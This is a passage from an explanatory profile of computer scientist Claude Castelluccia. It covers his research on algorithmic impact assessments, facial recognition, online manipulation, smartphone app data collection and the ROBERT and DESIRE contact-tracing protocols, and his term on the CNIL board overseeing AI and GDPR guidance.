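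Most of the duties for high-risk systems do not apply yet. According to Cooley's *Digital AI omnibus delays key deadlines introduces new rules*, a regulation amending the Act came into force on 27 July 2026. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives the new dates as 2 December 2027 for stand-alone systems in fields such as employment and access to essential services, including credit, and 2 August 2028 for AI built into regulated products. Clancy (2026) reported in *EU banks welcome high-risk systems breather from delay in AI act* that banks welcomed the delay.

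According to Danish Standards' *Digital Omnibus for AI approved*, the delay was partly meant to ensure that companies had the necessary technical standards and guidelines first. This gives some support to the 2019 warning about hasty legislation, since the EU had set deadlines before companies had the means to meet them. Raposo (2026), in *A Frozen Clock and a Frozen Problem*, considers the duties themselves excessive and says the delay has only bought time.

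Other amendments took effect sooner. One widened the legal basis for using personal data to detect bias, according to Orrick's *EU AI Act Update* (2026). This matters for the study's second question, because a bank cannot easily check whether its software disadvantages an ethnic group if it may not record people's ethnicity.

The similarities do not prove that the study influenced the Act. Kritikos (2019) summarises both studies in *Is algorithmic transparency and accountability necessary and/or feasible?*, a post on the Parliament's research blog, but Kritikos had managed them for the Parliament, and the post appeared two years before the Commission proposed the Act. The ideas also had other advocates. Castelluccia and Le Métayer credit the AI Now Institute, an American research organisation, with an earlier proposal for algorithmic impact assessments.

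### Facial recognition

In *Position Paper* and a longer report, *Impact Analysis of Facial Recognition*, Castelluccia and Le Métayer (2020) turned the idea of an impact assessment into a four-step method for facial recognition. They illustrated the method with an imaginary plan to protect trains from terrorists.

The assessors first consider the purpose, which is legitimate here. They then consider the means, checking every traveller's face against the photographs linked to valid tickets and against a police database. The plan may fail at this step, because a terrorist can buy a ticket and be unknown to the police. Luggage scanners might work better and would let people travel anonymously, though boarding would take longer.

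If the plan survives, the assessors ask whether it should use facial recognition, assuming the technology works perfectly. Staff could compare the photographs themselves, more slowly and probably at greater cost. The system might also spread to buses, cinemas and shopping centres, until nobody could go anywhere anonymously. The assessors wait until the last step to examine the actual product, including its error rates, its security and whether it works equally well for different groups.

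This order separates objections that better technology could resolve from those it could not. When French high schools wanted facial recognition at their gates, the CNIL objected that badges would control entry with less intrusion. More accurate cameras would not resolve that objection. The CNIL also criticised ALICEM, a French government app that used facial recognition to confirm people's identity online, because users had no alternative and so could not freely consent. The government could resolve that objection by offering another way to register.

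Castelluccia and Le Métayer wanted a public debate on facial recognition that kept a complete ban as an option, partly because a series of individually reasonable projects could together lead to mass surveillance. They took no position for or against the technology in general. Participants in the debate would have to say whether each of their claims was established, testable or political.

The two then joined the legal scholars Theodore Christakis and Karine Bannelier to study how Europe was using the technology. *Mapping the Use of Facial Recognition in Public Spaces in Europe* (Christakis, Bannelier and colleagues, 2022) sets out a plan for six reports and selects 25 cases from the EU and Britain for detailed study. For each case, the team asked how the system worked, whether it respected human rights and data protection law, and what extra safeguards the operator had provided. The work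 began before Castelluccia joined the CNIL in August 2021 and was independent of his role there.

Christakis and colleagues complained that politicians, journalists and activists often treated facial recognition as one thing. They also complained that Europe was debating new rules without a thorough assessment of how existing law applied. They found the legal definition of biometric data confusing, and feared that "biometrics-based data", a new category proposed by members of the European Parliament, would add to the confusion.

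### Manipulation

In *From Dataveillance to Datapulation* (2020), Castelluccia considers what organisations can do with the data they collect besides watch people. He coined "datapulation" for personalised online manipulation that uses data about its targets, either maliciously or against their interests. He excludes physical threats, so the manipulator can only observe people and control what they see.

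He borrows his framework from computer security, which aims to keep a system's secrets (confidentiality), protect it from interference (integrity) and keep it working (availability). He applies these goals to human judgement. An attack on confidentiality infers someone's personality or likely decisions from their posts, phone use or Facebook likes. An attack on integrity pushes them towards a decision, such as buying something they do not need or voting for a particular candidate. An attack on availability confuses or overwhelms them so that they cannot judge properly, as Russian propaganda has tried to do.

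As well as fake news, the framework covers manipulators who leak genuine private emails or exploit a bias without telling any lies. It also covers websites that leave people's wishes unchanged but make them hard to carry out, for example by hiding the privacy settings.

The evidence in the paper is stronger for influence in general than for personalised influence. In one experiment, Facebook altered the news feeds of more than 600,000 users, and those who saw more negative posts wrote more negative posts. The experiment measured what people wrote, not what they decided, and did not tailor the posts to each person's psychology. Another experiment showed that the order of search results could shift the preferences of undecided voters, also without requiring a psychological profile.

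The paper's most direct evidence is an experiment in which Jeremy Bailenson and colleagues blended political candidates' faces with those of the participants. People preferred candidates who looked more like them, and rarely noticed the change if their own face made up less than 40% of the picture. The paper also cites Cambridge Analytica, which aimed political adverts at people according to their psychological profiles, but gives no figure for how many votes the adverts changed.

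Castelluccia concludes that technical defences will not be enough. He says it is probably necessary to prohibit some manipulative techniques and regulate online profiling and targeting. He does not say which techniques, and he acknowledges that researchers first have to define manipulation and distinguish it from acceptable influence.

Since February 2025 the AI Act has banned AI systems that use manipulative or deceptive techniques to distort people's behaviour, if this causes or is likely to cause significant harm. The ban is narrower than Castelluccia's definition of datapulation. An advert that used someone's psychological profile to sell them a product they did not need would fit his definition, but it might not do enough harm to be illegal.

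## What part has he played in French technology policy?

Castelluccia worked with the CNIL for years before he joined its board. In January 2012, according to Inria (2014), the institute and the CNIL began Mobilitics, a joint project to find out what smartphone apps do with the personal data on a phone. The CNIL wanted evidence to base its recommendations on, and Inria's Privatics team wanted to study the technology and develop protections.

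### What smartphone apps read

The researchers wrote software that intercepted and logged an app's requests for data such as location or contacts. Achara, Baudot and colleagues, including Castelluccia, explain that an app does no harm if it reads an address book just to display it. The software therefore also checked whether the data left the phone.

Volunteers from the CNIL's staff used the phones in place of their own for about three months. They tested iPhones from November 2012 to January 2013 and Android phones from June to September 2014. CNIL's *Mobilitics, saison 2* (2014) gives these results:

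| Share of apps that | iPhone (189 apps) | Android (121 apps) |
|---|---|---|
| communicated over the network | 93% | 66% |
| read the phone's permanent identifier | 46% | 34% |
| read its location | 31% | 24% |
| read the address book | 8% | 17% |

A permanent identifier lets companies recognise the same phone in different apps. Of the iPhone apps that read it, 40% sent it over the network unencrypted. Apple and Google had introduced separate advertising identifiers that users could reset, but apps could bypass them by using other identifiers. Eighteen of the 58 apps on one Android phone read the serial number that operators use to block stolen phones.

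Many apps had a good reason to know a phone's location, but some checked it very often. On one volunteer's phone, Google's Play Store read the location from the mobile network 1.3 million times in three months, or about ten times a minute. The volunteer could not remove the Play Store, which came with the phone.

These figures measure how often apps read the location, not how often they sent it to anyone. CIO's *Mobile phone apps view private data more than necessary says French study* mentions an app for finding the nearest swimming pool in Paris that checked the location too often, apparently because of a programming error.

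The CNIL warned that a handful of users and a few hundred apps were not a statistical sample. The table does not show that Android was safer, because the two tests involved different apps and were more than a year apart.

The CNIL asked Apple and Google to give users better control, and asked developers to collect only the data their services needed. At the presentation of the first results, CNIL staff demonstrated a settings tool that limited what each app could read, and Castelluccia said Inria would consider sharing the code with Apple. Apple had begun asking users' permission for more kinds of data in September 2012, before the first test, so Mobilitics did not cause that change.

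### ROBERT and StopCovid

In spring 2020, governments wanted apps that would warn people who had been near someone with COVID-19. According to *De StopCovid à TousAntiCovid* (Fleury, 2021), the French app, StopCovid, received its official go-ahead on 8 April and appeared in app stores on 2 June. It was later renamed TousAntiCovid.

The app used ROBERT, a protocol that Privatics developed with Fraunhofer AISEC, a German security research institute. Inria's *Protocole ROBERT* (2020) explains how it works with the example of Alice, Bernard and Charles:

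1. When Alice installs the app, a central server gives it a set of pseudonyms.
2. Her phone broadcasts these over Bluetooth, using each for a limited time, and stores the pseudonyms it receives from Bernard's and Charles's phones.
3. If Alice tests positive, she can agree to send the server the pseudonyms her phone has collected. She does not send her own.
4. Charles's app asks the server several times a day whether he has been near an infected person. The server calculates his risk, and the app warns him if it is high.

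The server stores which pseudonyms it gave to which app and which of them an infected person has reported, but not anyone's name, phone number or location. Because the server calculates the risk, the health authority can change the formula as it learns more about the virus, or limit the number of warnings if there are not enough tests.

Castelluccia's part in ROBERT is difficult to separate from his team's. Inria credits the work to Privatics, which he no longer headed. Roca (2021) recalls in *TousAntiCovid (TAC), ROBERT, DÉSIRÉ et CLÉA* that the app began as one team member's personal initiative, but does not name the person. Castelluccia did co-write the team's April 2020 analysis of the risks of different designs, and he was the contact author for ROBERT's proposed successor.

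### The dispute over a central server

The main rival design was DP-3T, from a group of more than 25 European researchers. A user who tests positive sends out their own phone's identifiers, and other users' phones check whether they have received any of them. The group says personal data and computation stay on the phone. Its partners had belonged to the same European initiative as ROBERT's designers, but left it. Google and Apple then built a similar system into their phones, and many countries used it.

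Critics of ROBERT objected to the power it gave to one server. Kobeissi, Weine and Lipp (2020), in *Why StopCOVID Fails as a Privacy-Preserving Design*, pointed out that the server issues everyone's pseudonyms, so anyone who took control of it could expose all the app's users. With Bluetooth receivers around a city, the server's operator could recognise the pseudonyms and follow people's phones. Reports from infected people also reveal part of the record of who has met whom.

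The protocol's designers had assumed that the authorities running it would be "honest-but-curious", following the rules but trying to learn what they could from the data they received. Their specification, *ROBERT*, aims to protect users from such authorities. Roca, who also worked on the protocol at Privatics, replied to the critics that the app was meant for democracies, where a government could not add hidden functions without a public debate and the CNIL could inspect the system and impose penalties. His reply addresses the fear of government abuse better than the risk that a thief might copy the database.

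Privatics objected that DP-3T and the Google and Apple system let every phone find out which identifiers belong to infected people. A neighbour who records where and when each identifier appeared can then work out who was ill, and those people may face harassment or discrimination. Roca argued that anyone with a web browser could do this.

An official Belgian assessment had judged such attacks unlikely because they took considerable effort. Giles Hogben, who headed privacy engineering for Android at Google, defended the trade-off, saying a record of whom people meet is more sensitive than their infection status. Roca replied that the French app protected both. But it protects the record of meetings only if the people running the server behave properly.

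The choice therefore depended largely on whether one feared the authorities or other users more. Vaudenay (2020), a cryptographer in Lausanne, concluded that neither design protected privacy well enough and suggested looking for a third approach.

### DESIRE

Privatics soon proposed *DESIRE* (Castelluccia, Bielova and colleagues, 2020), which kept the central server but gave it much less information. When two phones meet, they use Diffie–Hellman key exchange to create a secret that only those two phones hold, instead of relying on pseudonyms from the server.

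Suppose both phones know the prime number 23 and the base 5. Alice's phone picks the secret number 6 and Bernard's picks 15. Each raises 5 to the power of its secret number, divides by 23 and broadcasts the remainder:

- Alice's phone: 5⁶ mod 23 = 8
- Bernard's phone: 5¹⁵ mod 23 = 19

Each phone then raises the number it has received to the power of its own secret number:

- Alice's phone: 19⁶ mod 23 = 2
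- Bernard's phone: 8¹⁵ mod 23 = 2

Both get 2, because both have calculated 5 to the power of 6 × 15. An eavesdropper hears 8 and 19 but not the secret numbers. With numbers this small, the eavesdropper could try every possibility, so DESIRE uses numbers far too large for that. The phones also pick new secret numbers about every 15 minutes.

Each phone computes the same two tokens by hashing the shared value. Bernard's phone, which broadcast the larger number, will use token 1 to query the server about his risk, and would upload token 2 if he tested positive. Alice's phone does the reverse. If she tests positive, her phone uploads token 1, and the server finds a match the next time Bernard's phone sends a query.

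With a single token, the server could connect Alice's earlier questions with her later upload and reconstruct her contacts. Her phone must also send the tokens separately, or through a trusted intermediary that mixes them with other people's, so that the server cannot tell they came from the same person.

DESIRE also prevents an attack in which someone records an infected person's Bluetooth messages and replays them elsewhere to cause false alarms. A stranger's phone would compute a token from the replayed message, but the infected person's phone would not have the same one, because it never received the stranger's message. The records on the server are safer too. The server encrypts each user's record with a key that it sends to the user's phone, then deletes its own copy of the key, so a thief who copied the database could not read the records.

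Users still have to trust the server to delete the keys and calculate the risk correctly. A dishonest authority could also install Bluetooth transmitters that exchange tokens with passing phones. When a phone later queried the server about those tokens, the server could determine where the phone had been, because each request contains a permanent identifier for the app. Castelluccia and his co-authors note that authorities have easier ways to track phones. They also describe a variant without the permanent identifier, in which the app sends a separate, unconnected request for each day.

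No version can stop a user from switching on Bluetooth only when near one particular neighbour. If the app later gives a warning, the user knows that neighbour was infected.

The 2020 paper mentions a fully decentralised variant, but the team opposed it because it would make infected people easier to identify. In *DESIRE*, Boutet, Castelluccia and colleagues (2021) instead presented it as one of three designs each country could choose from. All three would use the same tokens, so apps from different countries could still work together.

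They also built a prototype. It used about as much battery on a Samsung phone as StopCovid and the Swiss app, which was based on DP-3T. Three phones placed 80 centimetres apart correctly reported a risk, even with other devices transmitting nearby. The experiment did not measure how often the prototype would give false alarms to people who had kept their distance.

France kept ROBERT, and in June 2021, a year after StopCovid's release, Roca still described DESIRE as experimental. Boutet and colleagues complained that Google and Apple, by keeping their restrictions on how other apps could use Bluetooth, had in effect imposed their own system on governments.

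### On the board of the CNIL

In August 2021, two months after Roca cited the CNIL as a safeguard for the French app, Castelluccia joined the CNIL's board for five years. According to the CNIL's *Status & Composition* (2025), 13 of the board's 18 seats go to members of parliament, senior judges and representatives of other public bodies, and five go to qualified experts. The government appoints three of the experts, and the presidents of the National Assembly and the Senate appoint one each. Castelluccia must have held one of the expert seats, since he belonged to none of the other groups, but it is unclear who appointed him.

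The CNIL's *Rapport annuel 2025* (2026) lists him as the commissioner for artificial intelligence. Each commissioner usually follows one or more subjects, and all 18 meet weekly to discuss draft laws, decrees and the CNIL's own recommendations. Before the discussion, one member, the rapporteur, presents a report and a draft decision.

A separate six-member panel imposes sanctions. In September 2025 it fined Google €325 million and the online retailer Shein €150 million for breaking the rules on cookies, among other things. The annual report does not list Castelluccia as a member of the panel.

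During his term, AI became one of the CNIL's main concerns. The authority created an AI department in 2023 and made AI the first theme of its plan for 2025 to 2028. In 2025 it completed 13 practical guides and a checklist on how the GDPR applies to developing AI systems. Applying the GDPR was difficult partly because a model can memorise personal data, so deleting the data from the training set may not remove it from the model.

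National Law Review's *CNIL Publishes Recommendations on AI and GDP* (2025) summarises two of the CNIL's February recommendations. A company that trains a model on text from many public websites can publish a notice describing the types of source, with examples, instead of listing every site. It also does not have to keep people's identities in the training data just to answer their requests.

If the model itself contains personal data, people can ask the company to correct or delete it. The company may have to retrain the model, but it can refuse if this is not feasible, given the cost and how sensitive the data is. It should then follow new techniques that could make the deletion possible later. The CNIL would prefer that companies avoid the problem by anonymising the training data, or at least by making sure that nobody can extract personal data from the finished model.

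Another recommendation, in June, explained when companies can train a model on personal data without consent. They must have a legitimate interest, need the data to pursue it, and not harm people's rights disproportionately.

These rules leave companies considerable room for judgement, particularly over whether retraining is feasible. The whole board and the CNIL's staff produced them after public consultations, so they cannot be read as Castelluccia's own views.

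On 30 September 2025 he moderated a CNIL debate on how to reconcile the GDPR with the AI Act. Bredin Prat's *RGPD et Règlement européen sur l’intelligence artificielle* (2025) lists the speakers as a judge, a lawyer, an executive from a digital services company and the CNIL's director of technology. They discussed where the two laws conflict or support each other, and how to apply them.

By then the CNIL was preparing to enforce much of the AI Act as well. The government wanted it to check for banned AI practices and supervise many high-risk systems, including those used in employment and biometrics. Parliament was still considering the plan when the annual report came out in May 2026. The AI department had six people, and the CNIL's president, Marie-Laure Denis, said it would need more. Castelluccia and Le Métayer had warned in 2019 that regulators would need enough money and expertise to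 oversee algorithms.

Castelluccia left the board in August 2026 when his term ended. According to MLex's *French data regulator appoints five new board members* (2026), the new members, including Benjamin Nguyen, another computer scientist, took up their posts on 2 August. He is probably the Orléans researcher who compared ROBERT and DP-3T in a June 2020 talk, *Contact-Tracing / Exposure-Notification respectueux de la vie privée* (Nguyen, 2020).
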